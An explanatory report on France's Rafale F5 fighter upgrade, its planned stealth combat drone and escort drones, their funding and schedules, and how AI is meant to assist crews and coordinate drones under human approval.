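# The Rafale F5 and its combat drone: France's plans for AI and human authority in air combat

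## The DGA and the Rafale F5 upgrade

The Rafale is a twin-engine combat aircraft that Dassault Aviation builds for the French air force, the French navy and foreign buyers. France relies on it for air defence, strikes on land and at sea, and the airborne part of its nuclear deterrent. Its next major upgrade, the F5, should reach the forces in the first half of the 2030s. France also plans to fly uncrewed aircraft with the Rafale, including a stealth combat drone, and to have artificial intelligence (AI) take over part of the crew's work. The agency in charge is the Direction générale de l'armement (DGA), the part of the French defence ministry that designs, buys and tests weapons.

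### The client, the firms and the "standard"

The DGA is the intermediary between the people who fly the aircraft and the companies that make it. French officials call its role *maîtrise d'ouvrage*, roughly that of the client on a building site. It turns a military need into a specification, signs the contracts and judges whether the result meets them. According to Theatrum Belli's *En 2025, la DGA a franchi un cap historique*, it placed nearly €38 billion of orders in 2025, and the air force received 11 Rafales that year.

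The DGA worked out the contents of F5 with the armed forces' staffs and the directorate that manages military aircraft maintenance, according to the Ministère des Armées in *Rafale standard F5* (2024). Four companies do most of the work. Dassault makes the airframe and fits the other companies' equipment into it. Thales supplies the radar, the data links and much of the electronic warfare system, while Safran supplies the engines and MBDA supplies the missiles.

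The agency also has its own flight-test centre, DGA Essais en vol. According to a Ministère des Armées brochure on test flying, its test crews help manufacturers tune their equipment for the Rafale, for instance by mounting a new sensor on a test aircraft and providing targets for it. They also check on the state's behalf that the equipment meets the contract's requirements, and make a first operational assessment before the air force runs its own trials. They have worked on the Rafale's radar since the first version of the aircraft.

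A "standard" is a numbered package of hardware and software that defines what a Rafale can do. The DGA orders these packages one after another as threats change, rather than waiting decades for a new aircraft. Each package also helps to keep the Rafale attractive to export customers. The current standard, F4, improves the aircraft's connections and data processing, and adds a new software-defined radio, a new version of the MICA air-to-air missile and a digital jammer. In January 2024 the DGA ordered 42 single-seat F4s, the first due in 2027, as the Ministère des Armées announced in *Commande de 42 Rafale pour l'armée de l'Air et de l'Espace* (2024).

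### What F5 adds

The ASN4G leaves less room for delay than anything else in the F5 package. It is France's next air-launched nuclear missile, a hypersonic weapon for the 2030s, and the Rafale is the only French aircraft that could carry it when it arrives. Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Archives des Contrats de défense* records that the DGA gave MBDA the framework contract for its development in June 2026. Navy Rafales share the nuclear mission from the aircraft carrier Charles de Gaulle, so the change affects both the air force and the navy.

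An aircraft with such a mission has to get through modern air defences, and most of the rest of F5 serves that purpose. The STRATUS RS missile will attack ships and ground-based radars and missile launchers. The French armed forces want it to counter access denial, meaning defences with enough range to keep aircraft out of a region. *La DGA amorce le standard F5 du Rafale* (Dagouret, 2026) describes each of the five contracts of September 2026 that cover the remaining big items.

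| Equipment | Contractor | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| RBE2-XG radar | Thales | Detecting targets farther away, including those with a very small radar signature |
| IVDL data link | Thales | Fast exchange of data between aircraft despite jamming |
| SPECTRA F5 self-protection system | Thales and MBDA France | Detecting and jamming hostile radars |
| M88 T-REX engine (preliminary design only) | Safran Aircraft Engines | Raising maximum thrust from 7.5 to 9 tonnes |
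| Inertial navigation unit | Dassault Aviation | Keeping track of position with very little drift |

The new radar must fit in the same space as the current one but transmit with much more power. Detection range grows with the fourth root of transmitted power in the standard radar equation, so doubling the power extends range by only about 19 per cent. Better processing therefore matters too, and Thales is to increase the radar's computing capacity, partly to accommodate AI. The radar should also work with other sensors without the pilot having to intervene.

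That kind of cooperation needs a data link that works in hostile airspace, where an enemy can jam radio transmissions or use them to detect an aircraft. The IVDL link uses a new waveform that carries more data, is harder to detect and resists jamming. SPECTRA, the system that warns a Rafale of hostile radars and jams them, becomes fully digital to handle the denser, more complicated signals the DGA expects by 2035. The inertial unit calculates the aircraft's position from the aircraft's movements, which is useful where jamming has cut off satellite navigation. More thrust lets an aircraft carry more, or keep its performance as new equipment makes it heavier.

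F5 also changes the Rafale's central computer and opens up its mission system, the software and computers that tie sensors, displays and weapons together, so that the forces can adapt it faster and more independently. F4 had already moved in this direction, but it improves the aircraft's connections and leaves the rest largely familiar. F5 also replaces the radar, rebuilds the electronic warfare core and is meant to give the aircraft a new version of its engine.

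### How the update grew

The F5 upgrade planned in 2026 is larger than the one the government announced in 2024. On 8 October 2024 Sébastien Lecornu, then armed forces minister, presented the first orders at the Saint-Dizier air base. The Ministère des Armées already called F5 a true mid-life renovation, with a new radar, new electronic warfare equipment, new optical sensors, the ASN4G and cheap weapons for saturating defences. It also announced the first development contracts for the stealth combat drone, but did not mention a new engine. In mid-2025 FlightGlobal still listed the new engine, the T-REX, only as a likely addition. By August 2026 Parliament had written into law that France would develop the engine and fit it to F5, and had added STRATUS RS. FW MAG's *Dassault's Summer Pivot*, an account of the July 2026 briefing by Dassault's chief executive, Éric Trappier, sums up the change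 as a move from F4, a "bridge", to a much deeper F5 upgrade. *Rafale F5* (Lausson, 2026) reports that a French general now describes F5 as a "new aircraft".

The obvious explanation is the collapse of the New Generation Fighter (NGF), the crewed jet that was supposed to replace the Rafale. It was at the centre of the Future Combat Air System (SCAF in French, FCAS in English), which France was developing with Germany and Spain. The partners had aimed for service around 2040, and on that plan F5 could have been the Rafale's last big update. Germany withdrew in June 2026. *Successeur du Rafale* (Lausson, 2026) reports that France now intends to start work on a flying prototype of a successor in 2027 and on the production aircraft in 2029. France is still looking for partners. The new aircraft must be able to carry the ASN4G and operate from the next French aircraft carrier, the France libre.

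The chronology only partly supports this explanation. The radar, the electronic warfare system and the nuclear missile were in the plan by 2024, and senators were discussing STRATUS RS for the F5 in May 2026, a month before Germany left. The end of NGF did not create the redesign, but it made the redesign harder to cut, because France will have to rely on the Rafale for longer and needs it to stay effective. Newdick (2026), in *France Accelerates Rafale F5 Upgrade After Collapse Of FCAS Next-Gen Fighter Project*, links the acceleration of the work in September to the end of NGF.

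### Contracts signed, and the decision still to come

The DGA has approached the F5 in stages. In the first half of 2025 it paid for studies to reduce the project's technical risks, part of €4 billion of orders that the Ministère des Armées (2025) announced that July. The five contracts of September 2026 go further but are still preparatory. They let suppliers start on the equipment that takes longest to develop, before Dassault has a contract to integrate everything into a finished aircraft. For the engine, they cover only preliminary design.

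The larger step is the *lancement en réalisation*, the decision to begin full development. *Ça s'accélère grandement pour le futur Rafale F5 français* (Boero, 2026) reported that the DGA planned it for the end of 2026. By 5 December 2026, no public announcement had appeared. The launch was not yet late, but it would be wrong to describe F5 as fully under contract.

The schedule for test flights is firmer. On 2 November 2026 the DGA delivered Rafale B374 to its own flight-test centre, where it will stay as a flying laboratory. It replaces B348, which was on long-term loan from the air force. According to *La DGA livre un Rafale destiné aux essais du futur standard F5* (Guillot, 2026), B374 arrived as an ordinary F4.1 aircraft and will first carry removable measuring equipment for work on the current standard. Dassault will begin rebuilding it in the second quarter of 2027, and the test centre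 should get it back in 2028 with a test version of the onboard computer's software. Only then can it carry F5 sensors such as the RBE2-XG. If F5 is to enter service in 2033, the test centre will have about five years to find faults in those sensors using this aircraft.

### Fleet numbers and a moving date

French equipment plans rest on a programming law, which sets military spending and equipment goals for several years, but the money comes from each year's budget. The law of August 2023 planned €400 billion for 2024 to 2030. The 2026 update, *Loi no 2026-791 du 16 août 2026* (2026), raised that to about €436 billion and set out what the forces should have around 2035. F5 was competing for money well before the update passed. In a hearing on the 2026 budget, a member of the Assemblée nationale's defence committee named it among the major programmes that the year's equipment funds had to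 sustain. Those funds came to €47 billion in authority to sign contracts and €23 billion in payments.

The 2026 update gives a figure of at least 47 F5s around 2035, about one in five of the 225 combat aircraft in the air force and navy together. The same tables list 137 air force and 41 navy Rafales at the end of 2030, all of them F4s. Those 178 aircraft plus the 47 F5s make exactly 225, which suggests that the first F5s will be new aircraft and that the conversion of older Rafales, which "mid-life renovation" would normally mean, will come mostly later. The mention of "at least" 47 leaves room for some earlier conversions. Parliament did not divide the 225 between the two services, leaving the size of each fleet to a defence white paper.

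Early descriptions of F5 often gave a date of about 2030, but under the 2026 update France plans to have none in service at the end of that year. Officials were mostly vaguer about the date. In 2024 the ministry promised F5 for "the next decade", and since then the usual phrase has been the early 2030s. Business AM's *La France modernise ses avions de chasse Rafale* (2026) gives 2033 for entry into service. The realistic window is 2033 to 2035, because the first aircraft that France has rescheduled to receive as F5s are due in 2033 and 2034, and the first fleet target falls around 2035. That is a delay of three years or more from the early date, but a much smaller one from the ministry's written commitment.

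Part of the wait is deliberate, because France has asked Dassault to move a batch of deliveries from 2031–2032 to 2033–2034. The Sénat's defence committee, in *Actualisation de la LPM 2024-2030* (2026), puts the number at 22 and says that these aircraft, due as F4s, will now come as F5s. They would then make up nearly half of the 47. FW MAG puts the number at 20 and reports that the delay frees money for F4.3, the next step of the current standard, and for reducing the risks of F5. Neither source explains the difference.

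The argument for waiting is that an F4 delivered in 2032 would be out of date almost at once, and upgrading it to F5 would mean paying for much of its equipment twice. The Sénat committee was not persuaded. In its May 2026 report, it judged that the motive was more budgetary than military and that waiting would leave the forces with fewer available aircraft. The fighter fleet is already overworked, the navy's Rafales are ageing, and the squadrons with the nuclear mission also have other commitments. The committee feared a wider gap in the fleet at a dangerous moment, since the government accepts in its own strategic review that a major war could come by 2030.

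The argument about wear is the stronger of the two. Aircraft due in 2031 would have arrived too late for a war in 2030 anyway, but each year without new aircraft adds flying hours to the existing ones. The committee proposed enlarging the fleet from 225 to 255 by 2035 with 30 more F4s, 20 for the air force and 10 for the navy. This was part of a package that would have added €14 billion to the defence budget from 2027 to 2030. Parliament adopted neither the larger fleet nor the extra €14 billion. It did bring forward the strategic review that is to lead to the white paper, from June 2028 to July 2027, though the senators had asked for January.

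## A large stealth drone, or cheaper escort drones sooner

The stealth combat drone meant to fly with the F5 has been delayed much longer than the F5 itself, which has slipped by a few years at most. In 2024 Dassault expected the drone to be contributing to the air force by 2033, but under the law as updated in 2026, France plans only an operational demonstrator around 2035, and a first trial of escort drones around 2028. The change reflects a disagreement about whether to concentrate on a large drone that radar can hardly detect, or on cheaper ones that France could have earlier and afford to lose.

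### What nEUROn showed

The stealth drone is to build on nEUROn, a demonstrator built to test technologies rather than to fight. According to Dassault Aviation's *Unmanned combat aerial vehicle program kicks off* (2024), six European countries began the programme in 2003 under Dassault's management. The aircraft first flew in December 2012 and had made more than 170 flights by October 2024. It is a tailless flying wing that carries its weapons inside, because fins and bombs hung outside reflect radar.

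Test crews flew nEUROn against radars to measure how visible it was. In March 2014 it flew in formation with a Rafale and a Falcon business jet, and in September 2015 it dropped a bomb from its internal bay over a Swedish test range. Newdick (2024), in *Stealthy Uncrewed Combat Air Vehicle To Work Alongside Future French Rafale Fighters*, also mentions trials with crewed combat aircraft. The radar measurements are secret, so outsiders have to rely on others' assessments. Dassault says the programme met all its commitments on performance, schedule and budget. The Sénat's defence committee, which has no commercial interest in the aircraft, wrote more cautiously that its performance was regarded as promising.

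Specialists have flown the one aircraft about 170 times in just under 12 years, or about 14 times a year. Those flights cannot show what a squadron would cost to run, how quickly its radar-absorbing surfaces would wear, or how many of its drones would be fit to fly on a given day. Dropping a bomb over a friendly test range also does not prove that a drone can find a mobile missile launcher whose crew is hiding it, or survive the launcher's missiles.

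### The drone ordered in 2024

Dassault described the new drone as a complement to the Rafale, with stealth, an internal payload and autonomous control under human supervision. The company's chief executive, Éric Trappier, said that the drone would contribute to the air force's superiority "by 2033", which does not necessarily mean that squadrons will be in service by then. A large mock-up appeared at the Paris Air Show in June 2025. The Aviationist's *New Stealth UCAS Set to Fly Alongside Rafale F5* (2025) described the drone's main job as the suppression and destruction of enemy air defences (SEAD and DEAD), which means finding radars and missile launchers and jamming or destroying them.

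The drone's size is less certain. It reportedly has a take-off weight of about 17.5 tonnes and a single M88 engine, but Dassault's announcement includes neither detail, nor a range, payload or price. If the weight is roughly right, the drone would be much closer in weight to a fighter than to nEUROn, which weighs about 7 tonnes.

In the 2024 contracts, the DGA bought early studies and design work for the drone but did not commit to building the aircraft. According to Militarnyi's *UAE Withdraws From Financing Rafale F5 Due to Restricted Access to Technology*, Trappier has since said that the drone programme had not yet been officially launched.

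### Out of the bill and back into the law

The 2023 programming law mentioned nEUROn, but the bill to update it, which the government presented on 8 April 2026, did not. Jean-Louis Thiériot, one of the two deputies in charge of the bill, pointed this out six days later at a hearing with the air force's chief of staff, General Jérôme Bellanger (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 55*, 2026). Thiériot asked whether the "collaborative combat aircraft" (CCA) that Bellanger had been describing were nEUROn's successors, or whether a drone like nEUROn was no longer a priority. CCA is the American term for what the French law calls escort drones.

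Bellanger replied that nEUROn was at the very top of the CCA range. When another deputy, Damien Girard, pressed him, he said the forces were reconsidering the different types of CCA and had not decided between a drone like nEUROn's planned successor and something else. Bellanger headed the service that was to fly the successor, and he said this eighteen months after attending the launch ceremony.

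In May the Sénat's defence committee objected that the bill did not mention the drone. It amended the text so that France would give itself the means to build an operational demonstrator around 2035, to accompany the F5. The text later agreed by the two chambers, in the Sénat's *Projet de loi actualisant la programmation militaire* (2026), kept the demonstrator, which is to be of a stealth combat drone. It also provides for the development of escort drones, with a first trial around 2028. Bellanger had already announced that trial in April, before the committee's amendment, and Army Recognition's *France reshapes air force with armed drone squadrons and loyal wingmen strategy* also describes collaborative-drone experiments by 2028 as part of the update.

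The stealth drone was reinstated without the money the senators wanted for it. Their committee had listed its development among the uses of an extra €14 billion, which Parliament rejected. The law's table of air force equipment gives 2030 and 2035 targets for tankers, helicopters and surveillance drones. It also lists a French demonstrator of a sixth-generation fighter, also around 2035, but neither escort drones nor the stealth demonstrator. The commitment to the drone is therefore one clause in a report that sets directions for equipment policy.

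The law does not define an "operational" demonstrator. The word suggests an aircraft with real sensors and weapons that air force crews could try out in exercises, which would go further than nEUROn. A fleet would also require a production contract, spare parts, trained operators and mechanics, approved software and enough aircraft to absorb breakdowns and losses. nEUROn first flew nine years after the programme began, and France has not put a successor into production in the 14 years since. With a demonstrator around 2035, squadrons before 2040 look unlikely.

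### The reasons on each side

The senators mainly argue that France should keep its lead. They wrote that the main competitors are concentrating on this type of aircraft to preserve air superiority, and that France risks losing the advantage it gained through nEUROn. Dassault's Trappier made a related point at the launch, saying that innovation in aeronautics is built on experience. A team that has designed one stealth drone can design a better one, but only if it gets the work before its members retire or move on.

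There is also a tactical argument for a large drone. A drone that accompanies a Rafale on a long raid needs a lot of fuel, and to stay hard to detect, it has to carry both the fuel and its weapons inside, which makes it large. A small drone with bombs under its wings cannot do the same job.

Bellanger starts from the same mission. He told the deputies that his priority is to be able to attack, which requires suppressing enemy air defences. He wants an armed drone with at least some stealth to help breach them. It should be reusable but cost less than a fighter, and either the crew of the accompanying aircraft or a more distant command post would control it. These drones would take risks that a crewed aircraft should not, after still cheaper drones had weakened the defences by jamming, deceiving and overloading them with targets. More generally, he argued that the forces must sometimes accept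 lower performance in exchange for greater numbers.

The escort drones would cost less than a large stealth drone but would still not be cheap. When a deputy asked Bellanger to rank his needs, he put the CCA first, ahead of long-range attack drones like the Iranian Shahed and small drones that sell for a few hundred euros. He and the senators disagree over which aircraft should get scarce money first, but their positions are closer than the slogans suggest. Bellanger did not rule out a large stealth drone, and the senators asked for a demonstrator without asking to cancel the 2028 trial.

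### How much stealth is enough?

According to the radar equation, a radar's detection range varies with the fourth root of its target's radar cross-section, the measure of how strongly an aircraft reflects radar waves, just as it does with the fourth root of the radar's power. Suppose a radar detects an ordinary aircraft at 200 km, and a drone flying towards the radar at 900 km/h must come within 50 km to release its weapon. These numbers are illustrative, since the real ones are secret.

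| Radar cross-section | Detection range | Time in view before release |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary aircraft | 200 km | 10 minutes |
| 10 times smaller | 112 km | About 4 minutes |
| 100 times smaller | 63 km | Under 1 minute |
| 1,000 times smaller | 36 km | None |

Moderate stealth cuts the drone's exposure by more than half, which supports Bellanger's request for "a certain level" of it. But the remaining four minutes are long enough for a modern missile battery to fire. Only the stealth level in the table's last row lets the drone attack before this radar detects it, which is the best reason to pay for a design like nEUROn's. In practice, the advantage of that design is smaller, because radars with long wavelengths detect stealthy shapes farther away than the table implies, and decoys and jamming can protect a less stealthy drone during those four minutes.

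Losses also have to be weighed against price. If a stealth drone cost four times as much as an escort drone, and the enemy shot down 5 per cent of stealth drones and 20 per cent of escort drones on each mission, the average cost of losses per drone flown would be the same for both. For the price of 10 stealth drones, France could buy 40 escort drones. If the whole force flew every mission, about 13 escort drones would be left after five missions, against 8 stealth drones. The escort drones would remain more numerous through the eighth mission, but after ten missions about 4 would be left, against 6 stealth drones.

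On these assumptions, the cheaper drones suit a short effort to break open an air defence network, which is what Bellanger wants them for. The stealth drones hold out better in a long campaign, unless factories can replace the cheaper ones quickly. The result depends heavily on the price ratio, and no one has published a unit price for either aircraft. Bellanger's condition that a CCA must cost less than a fighter sets only a high upper limit.

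The large drone has the advantage in range and payload, but how much that matters depends on the mission. A drone that only has to find a radar and pass on its position can carry a sensor instead of bombs and leave the attack to the Rafale, but one that has to destroy several launchers deep inside hostile territory cannot be small. France has not published the range or payload it wants from either type.

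It has not published numbers either. Bellanger said he would like squadrons of bomber drones and squadrons of fighter drones, but he was thinking at least partly of expendable attack drones and of interceptors to shoot down such drones. He also said the future size of the Rafale fleet will have to take account of the arrival of CCAs. The air force currently overuses its Rafales by 10 to 15 per cent, so drones that could take over some of their missions would be useful well before 2035.

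The strongest argument for the cheaper drones is timing. Even if the demonstrator is on time, the first F5s will enter service without a stealth drone beside them. Large drone projects have also often been late. The Eurodrone, a big surveillance drone that France is developing with Germany, Italy and Spain, is already five years late, according to Bellanger. The 2026 update turns to less expensive French drones because the Eurodrone now looks less suited to a major war.

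Supporters of cheaper drones cannot easily dismiss the fear of losing nEUROn's lead, but a demonstrator in 2035 is a weak remedy. It would appear 23 years after nEUROn's first flight, and the law sets no date for starting work on it. The planned fighter demonstrator could preserve some of the same skills, such as designing stealthy shapes and internal weapons bays. But it could also compete with the drone for money and Dassault's engineers, since both are due at about the same time. Foreign partners might help. Bellanger suggested that cooperation could resume, notably with Sweden, which took part in nEUROn, though he warned that the partners' military needs differ.

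The stronger case is therefore for trying the escort drones first while starting early work on the stealth drone. The trial can show within a few years how much a Rafale crew gains from a moderately priced drone. Waiting for the stealth drone would delay that finding by most of a decade.

### What is known about the 2028 trial

Very little about the trial is public. In April 2026 Bellanger spoke of an experiment "before 2028", while the law puts it "around 2028". Aviation Week's *France Broadens CCA Ambitions With 2028 Rafale Trial* also gives 2028 and confirms that the drone will fly with a Rafale. Neither the law nor Bellanger named the drone or its builder, and he left open whether France would develop its CCA alone or with others.

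A flight in the summer of 2026 suggests what such a trial could involve. According to Clubic's *Nouvel exploit français avec un drone qui détecte un radar lointain* (2026), a drone from the French company Harmattan AI carried a new electronic warfare payload, NAMIB, alongside a Rafale F4. The drone detected a radar several dozen kilometres away, and the Rafale then simulated an attack on it. This basic sequence of a SEAD mission worked with the current Rafale standard, so France can practise it before the F5 arrives. The flight did not test whether the drone could survive near a defended radar or carry weapons. There is no evidence that France has chosen this drone for 2028.

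### Who will pay

The government has set aside money for escort drones, but its figures don't show how much. Catherine Vautrin, the armed forces minister, told deputies in April that the update would add €3.5 billion for combat aviation. In the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 46* (2026), she says this sum covers long-range missiles, escort drones and connectivity, but she does not break it down. She gave a separate figure of €8.4 billion for drones across all three services, €2 billion more than under the 2023 law, but her examples were infantry drones, naval drones and long-endurance surveillance drones.

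France had hoped that the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which ordered 80 Rafale F4s in 2021, would help pay for the F5. Air Data News' *France set to fund Rafale F5 alone after UAE withdraws*, citing the French newspaper La Tribune, says the talks ended in late 2025 and the UAE could have contributed several billion euros. The Emiratis wanted a larger role in development, including on optronics (cameras and other optical sensors), and France refused to give them that much access to sensitive technology.

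The April hearing with Bellanger is the best public record of the Emirati withdrawal, but it does not confirm it. The deputy Arnaud Saint-Martin treated the withdrawal as a fact and asked whether it explained why the government was not ordering more Rafales. Bellanger did not dispute the premise. He answered that France had bet on exports and had to rearrange its fighter fleet as a result, and that settling for a less capable F5 would have been disastrous. The quarrel did not end military cooperation between France and the UAE. Al-Monitor's *UAE France renew defense pact after Rafale jets controversy* (2026) reports that the two countries renewed their defence agreement in May.

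The talks concerned the F5, and none of these accounts shows that the Emirates had promised money for the stealth drone. The effect on the drone is indirect, because France now has to find more money for the aircraft, which leaves less for the drones that would fly with it. Leclerc (2026), in *« C'est fini. C'est derrière nous. »*, puts the cost without Emirati help at €5 billion and still lists a heavy drone among France's plans as of July, but that total does not show the drone's price.

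## What AI is meant to do in the Rafale and its drones

Whichever drones France buys, Rafale crews will have to direct them while flying their own aircraft and watching for threats. AI is supposed to make that manageable. French announcements often don't distinguish between three jobs for AI: helping the crew, flying the drone and coordinating several aircraft. AI that helps the crew is close to entering service, while AI for the other two jobs is mostly still planned.

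### Helping the crew

The clearest example is Talios, a Thales camera pod that the Rafale carries to find targets on the ground. Thales has added software that marks possible targets in the images as they come in. The Aviationist's *Thales TALIOS Targeting Pod Receives AI Upgrade* (2024) describes it as deep learning, in which software learns to recognise objects such as buildings and vehicles from large numbers of examples. The software runs inside the pod, so it still works when jamming cuts the aircraft's data links. According to Thales (2026), it finds targets 100 times faster than a manual search. The crew then confirms what the targets are, and the pilot makes the final decision to open fire.

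Thales gives no error rate alongside that speed, and errors determine how much work the software saves. For example, a pod might film 1,000 vehicles, 10 of them missile launchers. If the software catches 90 per cent of the launchers but also flags 5 per cent of the other vehicles, the crew will get about 59 alerts, and only 9 will be launchers. The crew will have 941 fewer vehicles to check but will miss one launcher. They could not safely attack anything based on an alert alone.

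The AI mode is part of F4.3, so it should arrive well before F5. In 2024 the plan was to introduce it in 2026, and in June 2026 Thales still listed F4.3 as the next standard. Army Recognition reports that the DGA and its partners have already assessed F4.3's sensors and communications in a test campaign, but gives no results for the AI. In 2023 the DGA, the navy and Thales also flight-tested AI radar software on an Atlantique 2 maritime patrol aircraft. According to Thales, the software estimated the size of hundreds of targets in seconds rather than minutes.

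In December 2017 the DGA gave Dassault and Thales a 36-month contract for a study, Man-Machine Teaming, with €30 million for about 40 projects involving small firms, start-ups and laboratories. Jean-Michel Hermer of Thales told Le Journal de l'Aviation that the future cockpit would know its pilot, provide the right information at the right moment and switch sensor modes by itself. In *Launch of the Man-Machine Teaming advanced study programme*, Thales promised that the human would be "constantly maintained in the decision loop".

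The projects were to start at level 2 or 3 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, roughly between an idea on paper and a first laboratory proof of concept. Hermer hoped to raise them by a level or two and did not expect tests on aircraft. The study was therefore a source of ideas for later development, and there is no public list of those the F5 will use.

### Flying the drone

Conventional software without AI can keep an uncrewed aircraft on course, fly it along a planned route and land it. AI becomes useful when the plan no longer fits the situation, for example when a new missile battery appears along the route.

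In 2024 the Ministère des Armées promised that the stealth drone would be able to refuel in the air and so operate over a wide area. According to Jennings, in *Dassault, Harmattan AI to accelerate artificial intelligence into France's combat aviation*, the crew of an F5 will use AI to operate it remotely from their cockpit. The crew can hardly steer a second aircraft by hand while flying their own, so they will probably give the drone an order, such as an area to search, and leave the flying to its software.

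There is no public information on how far the drone's software may depart from its orders, or on what it would do after losing contact. Contact will sometimes be lost because of jamming or because the drone has to stay silent to remain hidden. The drone could then carry on, wait or turn back, and the choice matters much more when it is carrying bombs.

The new drone has not flown, so there is no flight evidence for its AI. The nearest product with a date is a route planner that Thales expects to have available between 2028 and 2030. Thales gives the example of a helicopter crossing mountains in enemy territory, but also lists fighters and drones among the intended users. The pilot picks an object to photograph, and the software proposes routes based on efficiency, risk and the chance of surprising the enemy. The pilot chooses the route, so the software is closer to crew assistance than to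 autonomous drone navigation.

### Coordinating several aircraft

The ministry wants AI built into the stealth drone's mission system from the start, so Rafale crews can make the drone part of their tactics. Thales is working on software that would put tasks in order and divide them among aircraft.

Assigning drones to targets is partly ordinary mathematics. There are 24 ways to pair four drones with four targets, and 40,320 ways to pair eight with eight. A crew cannot compare them all, but a computer can find the best pairing in a fraction of a second once someone has scored each one. Scoring is the difficult part because it requires weighing the risk of losing a drone against the value of a target.

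Thales has some practical evidence, though not from air combat, having won a defence ministry competition in which three operators ran 19 drones and robots. It also proposes "autonomy contracts" for drones that have to reorganise during a mission. Commanders would set the rules and tasks in advance, and the drones could make decisions among themselves within those limits. Thales does not say whether a contract could include permission to fire.

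The number of drones one Rafale crew should manage is also undisclosed. The trial of "AI-powered 'wingmen'" planned for around 2028 (Business Standard, *France plans trials of AI-powered 'wingmen' for Rafale jets by 2028*, 2026) should give a first indication.

### One mission against a radar

A mission to suppress enemy air defences (SEAD) combines the three jobs. A radar has to transmit to detect anything, and a drone can listen for that signal without transmitting itself. One measurement gives only the radar's direction. To find the distance, the drone can measure the direction again from another place and calculate where the two lines cross. At 50 km, an error of just one degree shifts the line by almost 900 metres.

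| Step | What a machine could do | Public evidence with a Rafale |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Pick a radar's signal out of the background | NAMIB flight, July 2026 |
| Locate | Calculate the radar's position | NAMIB flight |
| Pass on | Send the position to the Rafale | NAMIB flight |
| Assign | Propose which aircraft should attack | None |
| Approve | Check the target against the crew's orders, then wait for a person to decide | None |
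| Act | Fly to the release point and release the weapon | Strike simulated by the crewed Rafale |
| Assess | Compare signals and images from before and after | None |

On 13 July 2026 Dassault and Harmattan AI announced a flight in which a drone carrying NAMIB, their electronic warfare payload, found a distant radar for a Rafale F4. According to Dassault Aviation's *NAMIB, the New Electronic Warfare Payload Successfully Completes a Collaborative Flight* (2026), development began only that January, and even a quadcopter can carry the payload.

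That is fast, but the companies published little about the test. They called the location precise without giving an error in metres, and did not say how many attempts they made or whether anyone tried to jam the link or hide the radar. NAMIB should also be able to identify the emissions it picks up, but the companies did not report that it did so on this flight. They also did not attribute any decision to AI. Conventional signal processing can detect and locate a radar, and nothing published about the flight shows that software chose a target, assigned the attack or approved it.

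Dassault Aviation's *Evolve and innovate* says the stealth drone will have "autonomous control (with man-in-the-loop)", meaning that a person must approve some action before it happens, but it does not specify which action. The natural reading is weapon release, though a person could also approve the route or the choice of target. The ambiguity mattered little in the July flight, because a crewed aircraft carried out the simulated attack. It matters much more for the stealth drone, which is meant to carry the weapon itself.

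Crew approval need not slow the attack much. A weapon flying at 900 km/h takes 200 seconds to cover 50 km, so a 10-second check of the target adds only 5 per cent to that time. Jamming is a bigger problem, because if it cuts the link to the crew after the drone has found the radar, the drone has to wait or turn back unless the crew approved the attack in advance. After the attack, it is hard for people and machines alike to tell whether a silent radar has been destroyed or just switched off.

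### Two algorithms on a Rafale

On 22 September 2026 Dassault announced that it had flown two new AI algorithms on a Rafale. It developed one in-house and the other with cortAIx, Thales's AI unit, and considers both mature enough for future Rafale upgrades. Dassault did not disclose what the algorithms do or how it set up the test (Satam, 2026, *Dassault Tests Rafale with New AI Technologies for Crew Support*). *Γαλλία — Δύο αλγόριθμοι τεχνητής νοημοσύνης πέταξαν με Rafale* (ΠΤΗΣΗ, 2026) adds that the algorithms do not yet have a contract, certification or a place in operational aircraft.

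Those gaps make the result hard to interpret. Dassault has not revealed whether the AI ran in the background while engineers recorded its output to study after landing, advised the crew, or controlled part of the aircraft. These would be very different tests. Dassault's description of the AI as "serving the human crew" suggests that it gave advice. Guillot (2026), in *Dassault Aviation a testé deux IA souveraines à bord du Rafale*, likewise expects the AI in the F5 to support crews and reduce their workload. The flights show that Dassault can fly new AI on a Rafale, but they are not evidence that AI has made a decision on its own aboard one.

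### Who builds the AI

Dassault has made three AI agreements on quite different terms. In June 2025 it signed a memorandum of understanding with AMIAD, the defence ministry's AI agency. The ministry created AMIAD in May 2024 to speed up the use of AI and coordinate all its AI projects, and the agency reports directly to the minister. Dassault Aviation (2025) describes joint research on "several air combat use cases" but does not list them or give a budget. AMIAD is therefore helping to develop technology it also oversees, which makes the DGA's separate role as tester more important.

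The partnership with cortAIx, signed in November 2025, is broader. According to Dassault Aviation (2025), it covers observation, situation analysis, decision-making, planning and control during operations, for both crewed and uncrewed aircraft. These tasks span nearly every step of the SEAD mission and go well beyond easing a pilot's workload. For now it is a research partnership, and its main visible result on the Rafale is one of the two algorithms flown in September.

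In January 2026, Dassault led a $200 million funding round for Harmattan AI, a company founded in 2024. Jennings reports that Harmattan will develop AI to help the F5 and the stealth drone work together. Dassault therefore has a financial interest in a company whose software it may have to judge against rival products.

The DGA also buys AI directly through framework contracts, which set general terms and let it order work piece by piece. Its MALICIA agreement with Thales is meant to get AI into Thales's products faster. A contract signed with Airbus in December 2025 is worth up to €50 million, according to Airbus (2025), but covers Airbus's own systems, not the Rafale.

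### "Sovereign", "controlled" and "supervised"

The companies use these three words in almost every announcement and rarely define them. "Sovereign" is the easiest to interpret. France wants to master the technology and avoid depending on other countries, which is also why it created AMIAD. A strict definition would require French control of the software, the training data and the chips. Dassault has not published the origin of each of these for the algorithms it flew in September.

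"Controlled" translates the French *maîtrisée*, which is closer to "mastered". The French word suggests that engineers understand how the system behaves and can keep it within limits, not necessarily that a pilot is controlling it at a given moment. "Supervised" implies that a person is watching, but the companies have not specified whether that person must approve an action first or can only interrupt it, which is a weaker role.

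Dassault says its work with cortAIx follows national and European ethical principles and regulations, and cites the EU's AI Act. The Act has little legal force for a combat aircraft, because Article 2 exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes.

Thales trains some models on data and builds others from explicit rules, and wants both to be explainable, robust and secure against attack. Engineers can check a rule by reading it, but they have to test a trained model largely by example, and lower error rates take many more trials to demonstrate. If a detector makes no mistakes in 3,000 independent trials, they can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about 1 in 1,000. To show a rate below 1 in a million with the same confidence, they would need about 3 million trials without a mistake. These results hold only for conditions like those in the test, and an enemy will try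 to create different conditions with decoys and camouflage.

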